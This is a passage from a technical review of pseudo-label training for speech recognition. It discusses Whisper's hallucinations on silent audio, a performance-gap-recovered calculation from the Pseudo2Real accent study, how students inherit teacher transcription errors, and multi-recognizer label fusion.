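Filtering the labels may not stop a student from learning Whisper's tendency to invent text for silent audio. Zolkepli argues that deleting hallucinated transcripts also deletes the silent clips from which a student could learn to write nothing. Sekoyan and colleagues dealt with this by adding 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts. But Zolkepli didn't test whether students inherit the tendency, and *Calm-Whisper* cites an earlier finding that Distil-Whisper, a smaller student of Whisper, hallucinates less than Whisper on long recordings.

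### Calculating PGR for speech

No published speech study appears to report performance gap recovered (PGR), though calculating it takes only three word error rates (WERs). Because a lower WER is better, both subtractions in the formula are reversed.

Lin, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo2Real*, provide most of what is needed. They adapted Whisper models to English spoken with ten African accents. The original small model had an average WER of 54.9%. After training on pseudo-labels it had 47.2%, and after training on correct transcripts of the same accents it had 41.0%. If the original model made the labels, then

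$$\text{PGR} = \frac{54.9-47.2}{54.9-41.0} = \frac{7.7}{13.9} \approx 55\%.$$

But a better model may have produced the labels. Lin and colleagues describe the usual teacher as one trained on correct transcripts from other accents, and theirs had a WER of 48.6%. If that model was the supervisor, PGR is only 18%, and all of the gain comes from the Hausa accent. On the other nine accents, the student's WER is within half a point of the teacher's and never lower, as one would expect if the student had copied the teacher almost perfectly. In either case, the main experiment is self-training, because it uses the same network as teacher and student.

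Lin and colleagues show that a student can learn its teacher's systematic errors. For example, one teacher transcribes "survived" as "as a vif", and the student trained on its labels later transcribes "survives" as "is a vice". To correct such errors, they train two copies of a model on accents that have human transcripts, one on those transcripts and one on pseudo-labels. They subtract the second copy's weights from the first's and add a fraction of the difference to the weights of the student for the new accent. This lowered the small model's average word error rate from 47.2% to 45.0%, but the rate for Hausa, where the errors were probably of a different kind, rose from 58.2% to 78.0%.

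The accuracy of a recognizer trained on human transcripts may not always be a true ceiling. *Better Pseudo-labeling with Multi-ASR Fusion and Error Correction by SpeechLLM* (2025) combined the outputs of several recognizers and used a language model that processes audio to correct them. On one of its two datasets, a recognizer trained on the corrected transcripts did better than one trained on the human transcripts, which probably contained mistakes.
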